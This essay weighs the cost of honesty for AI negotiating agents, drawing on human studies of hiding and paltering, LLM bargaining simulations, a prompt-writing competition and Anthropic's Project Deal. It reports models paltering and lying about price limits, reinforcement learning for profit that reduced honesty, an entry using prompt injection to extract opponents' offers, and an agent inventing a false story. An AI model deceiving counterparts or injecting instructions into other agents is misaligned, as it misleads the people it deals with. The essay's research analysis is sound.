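In *Hiding personal information reveals the worst* (2016), Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton ran seven experiments on "hiders", people who choose not to reveal something about themselves. In one, which John described in the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), participants chose between two possible dates. The "revealer" had admitted to unsavoury things, such as frequently not telling partners about a sexually transmitted disease. The hider had admitted to equally bad things but skipped some questions, so the hider was at worst as bad as the revealer. Participants still preferred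 the revealer.

In a hiring experiment, two candidates had to state their worst ever exam grade. One wrote "F" and the other declined to answer. Participants guessed that the candidate who declined had a significantly higher worst grade, but they thought the one who wrote "F" was more trustworthy and preferred to hire that candidate.

Models of disclosure cannot explain this result, because they assume silence hurts only through what the listener infers about the hidden fact. John, Barasz and Norton found the same penalty even when people withheld flattering information, such as having donated blood.

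The loss of trust also cost hiders money. In a version of the trust game, Player A got $5 and could send any part of it to Player B. The experimenters tripled whatever A sent, and B then chose how much to return. When A knew that B had declined to answer questions, A sent less. Suppose A sends $4 to a revealer but only $3 to a hider. The revealer then has $12 to divide, and the hider has $9.

People don't seem to anticipate this cost. John told the Harvard Gazette that most people expected to make a better impression by withholding unsavoury information than by admitting it. But Discover magazine reports that participants who played an employer preferred an applicant who admitted using drugs to one who didn't answer the question. John suspects that people learn the wrong lesson from experience, because they see a listener's shock when they confess something but can't see the listener losing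 trust when they don't. A firm could make the same mistake if it judges its agent only by the prices it gets and doesn't count the customers who never come back.

The penalty for hiding a price limit is likely to be smaller, for two reasons. First, John says the effect appears where people expect disclosure, as they do after a direct question on an application form, and warns against concluding that everyone should reveal everything. Experienced hagglers who ask for a limit don't much expect to get it. Second, an employer can learn something about an applicant's character from a grade or a drug habit, while a seller who learns that a buyer's limit is $80 mostly learns about the buyer's alternatives. The trust game shows that the penalty can be financial, but not how large it would be in a haggle over a bicycle.

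### What a direct question changes

Keeping quiet usually doesn't hurt an agent until someone asks. Rogers and colleagues describe how Schweitzer and Rachel Croson simulated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask direct questions never learned about the fault.

*Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999) reports that direct questions reduced deception in a first study of 80 people. In a second study of 74 pairs, the questions worked particularly well against omissions but may have increased outright lies. This makes sense because a seller who hopes to keep a fault quiet has to respond somehow when the buyer asks about it, and although many admit the fault, some deny it.

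A truthful agent can't deny a fact it wants to hide, so when asked directly it must disclose the fact, openly refuse to answer, or evade the question. How well refusing works depends on what the agent is hiding. If a seller says "I won't discuss the hard drive", the buyer knows to inspect it, since a seller with a sound drive would say so. The buyer learns much less from "I won't discuss my limit", because every seller has a limit and most would rather keep it private whether it is high or low.

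The wording of a question also affects how much people reveal. *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared questions that presume a problem ("How noisy are the neighbors?"), questions that presume none ("The neighbors are quiet, right?") and general questions ("How are the neighbors?"). In experiments on undesirable behaviour at work and on face-to-face job recruitment, people revealed more when the question presumed a problem. They inferred that the asker already knew something and would press the point.

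A bicycle seller could use the technique by asking, "How far above 45 can you go?" The buyer may then feel that denial is useless. An agent with a fixed rule against discussing its limit can give the same reply as before, provided it follows the rule. Asking may also hurt the seller's reputation, since people thought less of those who asked assertive questions about uncommon behaviour.

### The misleading truth

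Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, lets a negotiator avoid both lying and visibly refusing to answer. A truthful agent could do it, but a non-deceptive one could not. Rogers and colleagues asked 184 executives on a negotiation course how they misled people. Fifty-two percent said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 21 percent who said they told outright lies. Almost a third thought their palters were honest, while only 5 percent thought that about their lies.

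To measure how much negotiators gain by paltering, the researchers had 80 students each play a landowner and negotiate face to face with a trained actor playing the buyer. Land was worth $36 million to $44 million for housing and more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer's firm had always built housing but secretly planned a commercial development. When the seller asked about this, the actor told the truth, lied, or paltered by saying that the firm had "only ever developed residential property before."

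Each side then wrote down a figure in private. The buyer always wrote $60 million, the seller wrote the lowest acceptable price, and the sale price was the average of the two. The last two columns below apply that rule to the sellers' average figures.

| The buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Seller's average minimum | Price | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.64m | $56.82m | $3.18m |
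| Palter | 8% | $46.46m | $53.23m | $6.77m |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23m | $52.62m | $7.38m |

The palter more than doubled the buyer's gain. It provided about 85 percent of the extra gain that lying provided over telling the truth, and the difference between the palter and the lie could have been due to chance. In this case, a principal who cared only about the immediate deal would have lost very little by banning lies but allowing palters.

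No buyer in the experiment simply declined to discuss the firm's plans, so it doesn't show how much of that gain required deception. Some sellers might have guessed at housing anyway from the firm's history, and others would have wondered why a housebuilder wouldn't say what it planned to build.

Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards they rated the honest buyer's honesty at 5.99 out of 7, the palterer's at 2.98 and the liar's at 2.32. The palterer's and liar's ratings didn't differ reliably. The sellers' willingness to negotiate again fell by about 2.1 points for both the palterer and the liar, and by 0.26 for the honest buyer. In an online version with 155 people, participants thought an exposed palterer just as unethical as an exposed liar. People also judge a palter more harshly if it answers a direct question than if the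 speaker volunteers it, so an agent that palters only when asked for its limit would face the harsher judgment.

Rogers and colleagues also warn that palterers fail to reach agreement more often than honest negotiators. The land sale is poor evidence for this claim, because the buyer's figure was always $60 million and all three sellers who demanded more had heard the truth.

Palterers tend to think better of their own conduct than their targets do. A developer who forbids false statements and checks each of an agent's messages for them could share this favorable view, since palters would pass the check. Banning only false statements might even encourage paltering. In another of the experiments, people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Telling the truth gave them a 30 percent chance of a sale. One group could instead tell a lie that raised the chance to 80 percent, and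 55 percent of them did. The other group could instead palter, which raised the chance to only 60 percent, and 71 percent of them did.

An agent that palters also risks losing an advantage of being truthful, which is that the counterpart will believe it when its limit really is low. The sellers in the land experiment didn't give palterers credit for literal accuracy, so if a buyer's agent were known for paltering, probably nobody would believe its true claims either, even though a careful listener could still rely on their literal meaning.

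### Do people assume the worst?

If listeners reasoned as unraveling theory assumes, silence about a fact would protect nobody. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory and found that receivers who got no repeated feedback were not sceptical enough of silence. Senders therefore gained more by hiding bad news than the theory predicts. The hiring experiment fits this pattern. A fully sceptical employer would have assumed that the silent candidate's worst score was terrible, but participants assumed it was better than the other candidate's F, even though they judged the silent candidate harshly as a person.

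The earlier example of selling agents with costs of $20, $40, $60 or $80 shows how much such generosity is worth. The buyer values the item at $100 and offers a price halfway between that and the cost it expects the agent to have. If the buyer isn't very suspicious and expects a silent agent's cost to be $42, it offers $71. Agents with costs of $60 and $80 do better by disclosing their costs, while those with costs of $20 and $40 stay silent. The silent agents' average cost is therefore $30, so the buyer should have offered $65 and overpays by $6 each time. A principal with a cost of $20 gets $11 more than the $60 it would get from a fully sceptical buyer.

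Now suppose the buyer learns each seller's true cost after the sale. The buyer soon works out that silent sellers have an average cost of 30 and offers them 65, and unraveling then lowers the price to 60. With enough feedback, the buyer's mistake and the seller's extra $11 should both disappear.

Ordinary bargainers rarely get feedback this good. Someone who buys a bicycle for $55 doesn't find out afterwards that the seller would have taken $30. The excessive trust that Jin and colleagues observed could therefore last for years among people who haggle occasionally. It is less likely to last against a company whose software has negotiated thousands of similar deals. The company doesn't need to know any seller's limit, because its software can make low offers to sellers who refuse to answer and record how many accept.

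### When the agent refuses everyone

Most of these experiments concern a person who chose to hide something on one occasion, whereas an AI agent can follow a standing rule against disclosing its limit. This difference matters because John, Barasz and Norton found that people judged hiders negatively when the hiding was voluntary. A counterpart who hears "I don't give my limit to anyone, whatever it is" has less reason to take the refusal personally or to treat it as a sign of bad character or a high limit.

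The principal or the developer chose the rule against disclosure, so a customer may forgive the agent but resent the shop. The agent also can't truthfully cite the rule if the principal lets it reveal the limit whenever that would help.

Refusing could also hurt the agent because people who use chat windows to look things up may expect an answer to every question. John found that refusal does the most harm when people expect an answer. An agent that says at the outset that it is there to negotiate a price should face less resentment for withholding its limit than one that has just been answering questions about delivery and returns.

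Some evidence suggests that people can be less wary of machines than of human sellers who talk to them. In *Cynicism in negotiation*, Ert, Creary and Bazerman studied buyers who were unsure what the goods were worth but could expect to gain by accepting the offer. Most accepted when a computer made the offer, but significantly fewer did when human sellers made it and communicated with them directly. They attribute this to cynicism, which talking to the seller can arouse. A computer that only names a price gives buyers little to be cynical about. An agent that chats fluently and then declines to answer may seem more like the human sellers, so the result supports terse agents better than it supports AI agents in general.

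Even so, a truthful agent can combine a refusal with a deflection by saying, "I don't discuss my limit with anyone. What price would you take today?" The agent is then open about withholding its limit, which suits a non-deceptive agent, and it asks a question it wants answered. The painting experiment tested refusals and questions separately, so it is a guess that adding the question would regain some of the goodwill lost by refusing. A developer could test this by having an agent give half its counterparts the refusal alone and the other half the refusal with the question, then comparing prices, failed deals and how many people come back.

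## What language models do when they bargain in simulations

Developers can run comparisons like this cheaply in simulation by having two copies of a language model haggle repeatedly over a bag of rice. The experimenter sets both sides' reservation prices and can read every message, so false claims are easy to spot. So far, though, researchers have mostly measured how honest models are when nothing stops them from lying, rather than how much honesty would worsen their deals.

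### Ten groceries

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models bargain over ten cheap goods, including rice, soap and canned tuna. In every negotiation, the buyer and the seller were copies of the same model. For rice, the experimenters drew the seller's minimum price at random from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's maximum from $2.10 to $3.00, so a profitable deal was always possible. Both agents sent a message and an offer at the same time in each round, for up to six rounds. They traded at the midpoint of their offers once the buyer's offer matched or exceeded the seller's.

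In one condition, both agents knew both limits. In a second, only the buyer knew both, and in a third, only the seller did. In the fourth, each agent knew its own limit and the range the other's came from. There were eight trials for each good in each condition, for a total of 320 negotiations per model.

GPT-5.2, which was also one of the contestants, rated the agents from 0 to 4 on how honest they were about their own limits. An agent scores 2 if it withholds its limit without lying or misleading. The table covers the two conditions in which one side knew both limits. Failed deals count as zero in its shares.

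| Model | Honesty of the informed seller | Share won by the uninformed buyer | Honesty of the informed buyer | Share won by the uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 70% | 1.02 | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 69% | 1.01 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 66% | 1.16 | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 59% | 1.26 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 58% | 1.23 | 64% |

The informed agents scored about 1, which means their claims were misleading but technically true. Outright lies were less common. In one sale of a loaf of bread, neither side knew the other's limit. The seller, Claude Opus 4.7, could accept as little as $1.32 but wrote "I can't go below $2.30." The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, and the seller got 74 percent of the surplus.

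### The side that knew less earned more

In both of these conditions and with all five models, the uninformed side won more than half of the surplus, the opposite of what bargaining theory predicts. Negotiators whose limit the other side knew also did better than those in negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit. Buyers won 15 to 18 percentage points more of the surplus, and sellers won 5 to 21 points more.

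Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the informed side tends to concede towards an extreme opening offer from the uninformed side. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four language models with human negotiators, also found that models anchor at the extremes of the range of possible agreements. A simple calculation shows how this anchoring could produce the result. Suppose a rice seller's limit is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, the averages for rice. The buyer knows only that the seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, so it opens at $1.20. The seller knows that the buyer can't pay more than $2.55, so it opens there. If both concede at the same pace, they meet at about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75 percent of the surplus.

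If the seller hadn't known the buyer's limit, it could have opened at $3.00, the top of the buyer's range. The two would then have met at $2.10 and split the surplus equally. If both had known both limits, they would have opened at $1.65 and $2.55 and also met at $2.10. The real agents did split the surplus roughly equally in those two conditions. On this account, knowing the other side's limit hurts an agent by stopping it from making outrageous demands.

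Some informed agents were more generous than that. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer knew that the seller of a pack of bottled water would take as little as $3.03, but opened at $3.50. The seller, knowing only the range, asked for $4.75. They settled on $4.10, which gave the seller 58 percent.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also suggest that prices were lopsided partly because the uninformed agents tended to trust what they were told. But trusting a misleading claim should make an agent concede more, and the uninformed agents did better than the informed ones. The misleading claims evidently didn't make up for the informed agents' weak offers. Honest informed agents might have earned even less, but the study didn't test this because no condition forbade misleading claims.

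### Why copies of one model can't settle it

Claude Opus 4.7 was the least honest of the five models, with an average honesty score of 1.11 across all its negotiations. GPT-5.5 scored about 1.36. The models' average earnings differed by at most 1% of the total surplus, but this does not establish that the more honest models gave up nothing.

The models' average earnings would have been nearly equal however honest they were. When two copies of one model make a deal, their shares add up to 1, so the average share is one half. Whatever one copy gains by lying, the other loses. The average can fall below one half only when talks fail, and at least 97.5 percent of talks succeeded in every condition. GPT-5.5 reached a deal every time and averaged 0.500, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached one about 98.5 percent of the time and averaged 0.492.

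When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller was less honest than the buyer with all five models. The seller earned more than the buyer with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, but less with the two Claude models, even though the Claude Opus 4.7 seller had the lowest honesty score of all, 0.96. If lying paid well in this game, that seller should have done better. But this is weak evidence, because buyers and sellers also had different instructions.

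A better test is to match different models against each other. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) did this with 13 models, using exercises adapted from MBA negotiation courses. Gemini 3 Pro lied about 40 percent of the time, GPT-5.2 about 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 32 percent, while xAI's models ranged from single digits to roughly the low teens. Frequent liars didn't reliably win. In a single-price haggling scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than most of the other models, while xAI's Grok 4 came fifth, and third when the experimenters gave the models extra help with planning. But the models also differ in how well they bargain, so these rankings can't show how much worse any one model would do if it were banned from lying.

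### Training for profit

Off-the-shelf models may be bad at lying for profit because nobody trained them to do it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries many approaches, and those that earn the most reward are strengthened. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if the talks failed, and did not depend on honesty. They trained the buyer against an untrained seller, then the seller against an untrained buyer, using two methods, GRPO and CISPO.

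The table shows the changes in the condition used for training, where the trained side knew both limits. Prices and shares are in percentage points of the surplus.

| Agent trained | Change in price when they agreed | Change in the trained agent's share | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −45 | +34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −46 | +37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +35 | +31 | −0.44 |
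| Seller, CISPO | +47 | +18 | −0.72 |

Training for profit increased the agents' profits but made them less honest, which is a concern for anyone who plans to train a negotiator on its earnings. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) describes a recurring finding that agents behave worse when honesty is not the most profitable choice, and proposes that marketplaces set penalties to make it so.

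It is less clear that the dishonesty produced the profits. The seller whose honesty fell most gained least, partly because its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other seller. The standard training rewarded each attempt for its rank against 15 others at the same deal. In a further test that rewarded the share itself, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell only half as much, by 0.18, but its share still rose by 33 points, compared with 37 under the standard training.

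The honesty scores may reflect tough offers as well as false statements. In a sale of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, the buyer opened by bidding its full limit, and they traded at $5.84. After the experimenters trained one model to play both roles, the seller opened with a bland remark about wanting a fair price for both parties and asked for $7.00. They traded at $6.50, so the buyer lost money. The judge gave the seller 0 for honesty, although its opening message made no claim about its limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the problem to the offers, not the language, and a truthful agent could have made the same offers.

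The untrained opponents were also easy to exploit. With the CISPO seller, the average price was above the buyer's limit, and the buyer's average share fell from 63 percent to minus 3 percent. A sensible buyer would reject such prices, but this one had not been trained to do so. Profits from an opponent that never learns are therefore a poor guide to what a seller would earn by lying to a firm that updates its software.

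When the trained model bargained against itself, the result favoured the seller and fewer deals went through. When only the buyer knew both limits, the CISPO version realised 83 percent of the possible surplus, down from 90 percent before training. Two agents trained to be greedy can therefore earn less in total than two without that training.

### What a known limit costs

The bargaining experiments in *Who Should Know What?* use newer models and come closer to measuring what secrecy is worth. A buyer and seller take turns sending messages and offers about a single item. Each knows its own limit and that both limits lie between 20 and 100. In the first condition, neither learns anything more. In the second, a verifier tells both that a profitable price exists. In the third, each also sees the other's limit. Ten models each bargained with a copy of themselves over 15 pairs of limits, with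 either side starting.

The experimenters scored each result from 0, for a failed deal, to 1, for an equal split. The score is 4 times the product of the two shares, so a split of 64 to 36 scores 0.92 and a split of 96 to 4 scores about 0.15.

With six messages, revealing both limits, rather than only confirming that a deal was possible, raised the average score for seven models and lowered it for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83, while Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok 4.7 reached agreement more often when both limits were known, 100 percent of the time instead of 80, but its agreements were much more lopsided. With four messages, GPT-5.1's agreement rate also rose, from 70 to 93 percent, while the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24.

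Who loses depends on who can make the last offer. With only two messages, the first agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The next table shows the responder's share of the surplus when GPT-5.1 made a deal under this rule. The dollar figures apply those shares to the $50 surplus on the bicycle.

| Who responds | Limits hidden, but a deal is known to be possible | Both limits known | Loss on the bicycle |
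|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 31.2% ($15.60) | 2.7% ($1.35) | $14.25 |
| Seller | 27.4% ($13.70) | 0.4% ($0.20) | $13.50 |

The buyer's figures are close to those in the simplest model of a take-it-or-leave-it seller, where a silent buyer gained $15 and a buyer who revealed the limit gained nothing. The buyer's figures exclude talks that failed, which is more likely when limits are hidden. But even if only 70 percent of talks succeeded, a buyer with a hidden limit would average about 22 percent of the surplus, far more than 2.7 percent.

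In this table each side also learned the other's limit, so it isn't a pure test of exposure, though knowing the seller's limit shouldn't help a buyer that can only say yes or no. The experimenters also tried revealing both limits to one side alone. With two messages and the seller starting, sellers using each of the ten models earned more when they knew the buyer's limit than when they knew only that a deal was possible. When the buyer started, knowing the buyer's limit left sellers' earnings unchanged or lower with nine of the ten models. A known limit therefore reduces an agent's earnings when the counterpart makes the final offer, but may not when the counterpart can only respond.

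Another experiment, an auction with three buyers and three sellers, supports this. All the traders knew how the buyers' values and sellers' costs ranked. The sellers' share fell with all four models tested when only the buyers also learned the exact figures, and it rose when only the sellers did.

These results conflict with those from the grocery negotiations, where exposed agents did better. One likely reason is that the grocery agents made their offers at the same time and always traded at the midpoint, so knowing a limit didn't let either side dictate the price. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues got similar results in preliminary trials with alternating offers, so the rules can't fully explain the conflict. The instructions also differed. Their agents played characters such as a budget-conscious shopper, while the agents in *Who Should Know What?* read that they would get no extra reward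 for agreement, equality or fairness.

More time can also reduce the loss from having a known limit. When both limits were known and negotiations went from two messages to six, the average score of GPT-6 Sol's agreements rose from 0.06 to 0.83, and that of Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.24 to 0.92. These models usually gave a counterpart whose limit they knew a decent share if it had time to object. Grok 4.7's sellers, however, still took 98.7 percent of the surplus when they started and got only 17.4 percent when they responded. An agent that can't tell which kind of counterpart it faces should not disclose its limit.

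GPT-5.1 also behaved worse near the deadline. In a six-message negotiation, the fifth message is the last chance to make an offer. When both limits were known, GPT-5.1 made a final offer at that point in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those 17 it demanded more than it had before. When the limits were hidden, it made only 5 final offers and raised its demand in 2 of them. A buyer that reveals its limit early in friendly talks may therefore face a higher demand at the end.

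### A believed lie that earned nothing

One conversation from these experiments shows that a lie can succeed and still lose the liar money. A Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of $22.40, and a GPT-5.1 buyer would pay up to $26.60. Neither knew the other's limit. When the buyer offered $25, the seller noted in its private reasoning that it would make $2.60 at that price. It then told the buyer that $25 was below its cost and asked for $34.

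The buyer took the claim into account, concluding in its private reasoning that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above $25. It made a last offer of $26. The seller again said this was below cost and refused, giving up $3.60.

A truthful seller could have asked for more, or said "I won't sell at 25" if it meant to hold out, and still taken the $26 without contradicting itself. But the lie may not have caused this seller to refuse. Language models sometimes make obvious mistakes about their own interests. In 13 of 180 negotiations with hidden or partly hidden limits, the same model, as buyer or seller, tried to accept a loss-making price. In 11 of those cases, it recommended refusing in its written explanation. Errors this frequent could easily hide a small effect of honesty on earnings.

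### Warm agents and stolen limits

In the simulations described so far, researchers wrote the agents' instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues instead held a competition in which 253 people from around the world wrote them. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date, and bargained with every other agent over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. An early version of the paper covered about 120,000 negotiations, and a later one covered more than 180,000. The paper has since appeared in *PNAS*.

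One entry, "The Art of the Deal", told its agent to lie, deceive and manipulate to win. It was the closest the competition came to an agent with full freedom to lie, and it did badly. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and the many failed deals made it hard to earn much. But its instructions also called for personal attacks, threats and extreme demands, any of which could have driven the others away, so an agent that lied politely might have done much better.

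Another model rated every set of instructions for warmth from 0 to 100. Warmer agents made more deals. For price haggling, the regression in the early version predicts that the coldest agents reach agreement about 55 percent of the time and the warmest 73 percent. Warmth had no reliable effect on how much an agent earned in these negotiations. In the negotiations with several issues, the warmest agents earned about 22 percent more points overall than the coldest, but about 3 percent fewer when counting only negotiations that ended in a deal. Agents whose instructions stressed dominance earned slightly more from each of those deals.

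A truthful agent can be very warm, and may need to be after a refusal, but some forms of warmth are dishonest. A very warm entry called "Mr. Nice Guy" had instructions to act as though it weren't thinking of its own gain. A non-deceptive agent couldn't do that, because its job is to get its principal a good price.

The competition also showed that an agent instructed to keep information private can be tricked into revealing it. One of the most successful entries at claiming value used prompt injection, which is text that another agent mistakes for legitimate instructions, to get opponents to reveal the offers they were planning to make. A truthful agent may not use this trick, because it depends on deceiving the other agent, but it still has to withstand it. Opponents' ratings of their dealings with this entry put it in the bottom 12 percent of the competition.

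The overall winner kept its own information private and did not steal other agents' secrets. Its instructions required it to prepare thoroughly, set a walk-away price and hide its reasoning from the counterpart. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its opponents' satisfaction. This suggests that an agent can withhold a lot of information and still leave its opponents satisfied. It was free to lie, though, so its results don't measure what a truthful agent would earn.

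A counterpart can also learn about an agent's limit without tricking it. *TERMS-Bench* instructs the buyer to infer the seller's hidden limit from its language and from how its prices move. An agent that refuses every question but halves its price cuts each round may still reveal roughly where it will stop. Withholding the limit from the agent, as with Schelling's messengers, protects against prompt injection but not against this inference, because the agent's concessions will still shrink as it approaches whatever figure it has.

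### The comparison nobody seems to have made

None of these experiments compares a model that may lie with the same model when it must never lie but may refuse to answer, and a literature search found no study that does. Researchers have measured lying or tried to reduce it, but have not worked out what a truthful agent would earn.

An early example, AI-LIEDAR (Su et al., 2024), put models in situations where telling the truth conflicted with their goal, and found that every model was truthful less than half the time. Models instructed to be truthful still sometimes lied. However, the paper also counts concealment as a partial lie. The results show that instructions alone may not produce a truthful agent, but they reveal little about what an agent would lose by being truthful.

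The closest attempt to train for honesty is *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated four kinds of dialogue, including one in which a seller describes a house to a buyer. Eight models deceived their listener in about 26 percent of turns, even when their instructions seemed harmless. The researchers then trained a model with a penalty for deception, which cut deception by 77.6 percent compared with other models trained to follow instructions.

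Abdulhai and colleagues measure deception by how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth. This measure catches paltering (misleading someone with true statements) as well as lies, but it may be too strict for bargaining. If a buyer refuses to reveal a limit of $80, the seller's guess stays as wrong as it was, so their penalty on wrong beliefs could teach the agent to reveal its limit. To train a truthful negotiator that keeps its limit private, developers would have to apply the penalty only when the agent makes the listener's beliefs less accurate, or only to beliefs about facts other than the limit.

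The missing experiment would have one model bargain against the same set of opponents under three rules: free to lie, free to withhold but not to lie, and required to answer truthfully. If shares of the surplus typically vary by about 25 percentage points from one negotiation to the next, roughly 400 negotiations under each rule would be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. The whole comparison might cost about $1,000, which is roughly what Miceli-Barone and colleagues spent on some 1,300 negotiations with commercial models, including the judge.

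The choice of opponents would matter more than the number of trials. Half of them should know which rule the agent follows, because a reputation for truthfulness can help or hurt the agent. Some should remember earlier negotiations, so they can learn to ignore a liar. Some buyer-seller pairs should have no price that is profitable for both sides. In the grocery experiment a deal was always possible, so a seller that heard "I can't go above $2.20" could disbelieve it and hold out for more without risking a real sale.

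## What happened when AI agents traded for real owners

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded things that people owned, so a bad price could leave someone worse off, unlike in a simulation. For one week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let copies of its model Claude buy and sell for them on a message board like Craigslist. The employees then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

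Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic paid them that amount, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent, as a gift card. Once trading began, no agent could consult its owner.

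Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants didn't learn which until the end. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each.

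### "Up to $100" for a bicycle

An employee named Rowan wanted a bicycle and asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Before anyone offered a bicycle or asked about money, the agent posted that it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket". An agent for a colleague, Celine, offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some care, at "around $75 but open to talking it through." Rowan's agent offered $55, Celine's agent suggested splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's accepted.

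The cowboy's opening was a blunder by ordinary negotiating standards, because a tough seller could have demanded $99. Celine's agent instead asked for $75, well under the announced figure, and said it was open to talking, which revealed that Celine would probably take less. Both agents volunteered information about their limits, and neither seems to have exploited what it learned.

The $100 may not have been much of a secret, though. Everyone in the market had the same budget, so the announcement revealed little except that the agent might spend all of it on a bicycle. The agent also said the money was for "the right ride", and a worn folding bike may not have qualified. Rowan's limit for this bike could have been $100 or $66. Advertising a generous budget may also attract people who hadn't thought of selling, a purpose that a reply to a seller doesn't serve. A truthful agent could probably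 get most of that benefit by saying it was keen and would consider any bicycle.

In one of the mixed markets, Haiku represented Celine and sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. If Rowan's agent announced its $100 there too, the announcement can't by itself have pushed the price up to $65. The announcement might explain some of the $27 difference if the agent made it only in the $65 sale. Anthropic would need to repeat the sale many times with and without the announcement to measure its effect, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* did with its simple rule-based agent.

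While haggling, the cowboy also pleaded, "I ain't got much". This was close to a false claim about a limit, since the buyer had $100 to spend. But Rowan had asked for the act, Celine's agent could already see the $100 figure, and nobody would mistake the program for a poor cowboy. The same plea would be more troubling from an agent that hadn't disclosed its budget, because the seller might then lower the price in response.

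### A five-dollar limit

The ping-pong balls are a clearer case of an agent disclosing its limit. Another employee, Mikaela, had told her agent that it could buy itself one gift for under $5. The agent offered $3 for the balls and explained the instruction, including the $5 limit, in the same message. That limit came from a private instruction, not a shared budget. The seller's agent replied that the sale felt "cosmically correct," though it could have asked for $4.99.

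At most $2 was at stake, and the friendly reply doesn't show how a stranger would behave. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and Anthropic had given them the money. Half of the deals in the four markets were for $12 or less. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive. If a firm's purchasing agent opened by revealing the most it would pay, the supplier would be more likely to take advantage of that information.

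Other agents kept their limits private without lying or refusing to answer anything. When Rowan's agent advertised a painting of a jack-o'-lantern for $10, an agent running on Haiku said that it loved spooky art and asked whether the price was flexible. Its praise suggested that it was keen but didn't reveal how much it would pay. Haiku, the weaker model, revealed less about money than Opus had with the bicycle, but two messages are too few to rank the models.

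Anthropic could measure how common such disclosures were. It recorded the lowest price each seller would accept and used those prices in its statistics, so it could search the messages behind all 782 deals in the four markets for agents that stated the seller's limit, misstated it or declined to give it. Buyers' limits would be harder to determine. The interviews asked people what they would pay, but Rowan probably couldn't have given a limit for a folding bike with defects before anyone had offered one.

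### False statements that earned nothing

One agent offered a colleague a free day with its owner's dog. In the long exchange that followed, Claude, acting as the agent for an employee named Alé, said it was only now "circling back" because it had been busy moving into a new home, where it had got an interesting chair. Claude made this story up, though there was no price to negotiate and the story couldn't have earned Alé anything. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online instead of acting as an AI agent.

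If Claude didn't recognise the story as false while writing it, the story wasn't a lie in the strict sense. It would still be a negligent falsehood under the standard Evans and colleagues proposed, since an AI agent should know that it hasn't moved house. Removing a negotiator's incentives to lie wouldn't prevent falsehoods like this one.

They also matter for price, because a seller who has just caught an agent inventing a chair has less reason to believe it when it says it can't pay more than 45.

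### What the owners asked for

The interviews show some of the tactics people want from an agent. Mark wanted his to seem nice and "not a haggler" because it would be dealing with his coworkers. Brian told his to negotiate hard and start with very low offers. A truthful agent could follow either instruction. In the requests Anthropic quotes, no one asks the agent to misstate a limit, or even to keep one secret.

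That may reflect the setting. People who will soon meet to hand over a snowboard have good reason to negotiate gently. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the owners were strangers with nothing to collect, and at least one entrant told an agent to lie. A purchasing department might give its agent different instructions from either group.

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who wanted aggressive bargaining. The table compares how much that instruction and the model each affected prices.

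| Change | Effect on the price | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's agent uses Opus instead of Haiku | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Buyer's agent uses Opus instead of Haiku | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Seller asks for aggressive bargaining | About $1 higher | No |
| Buyer asks for aggressive bargaining | $0.56 higher | No |

The third row adjusts for asking prices, which aggressive sellers set about $26 higher on average. Before that adjustment, their goods sold for roughly $6 more. Some of these sellers may have owned better goods, but if the higher asking prices did raise sale prices, a truthful agent could set them too.

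The opening price also mattered in one of Anthropic's examples of the stronger model's advantage. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

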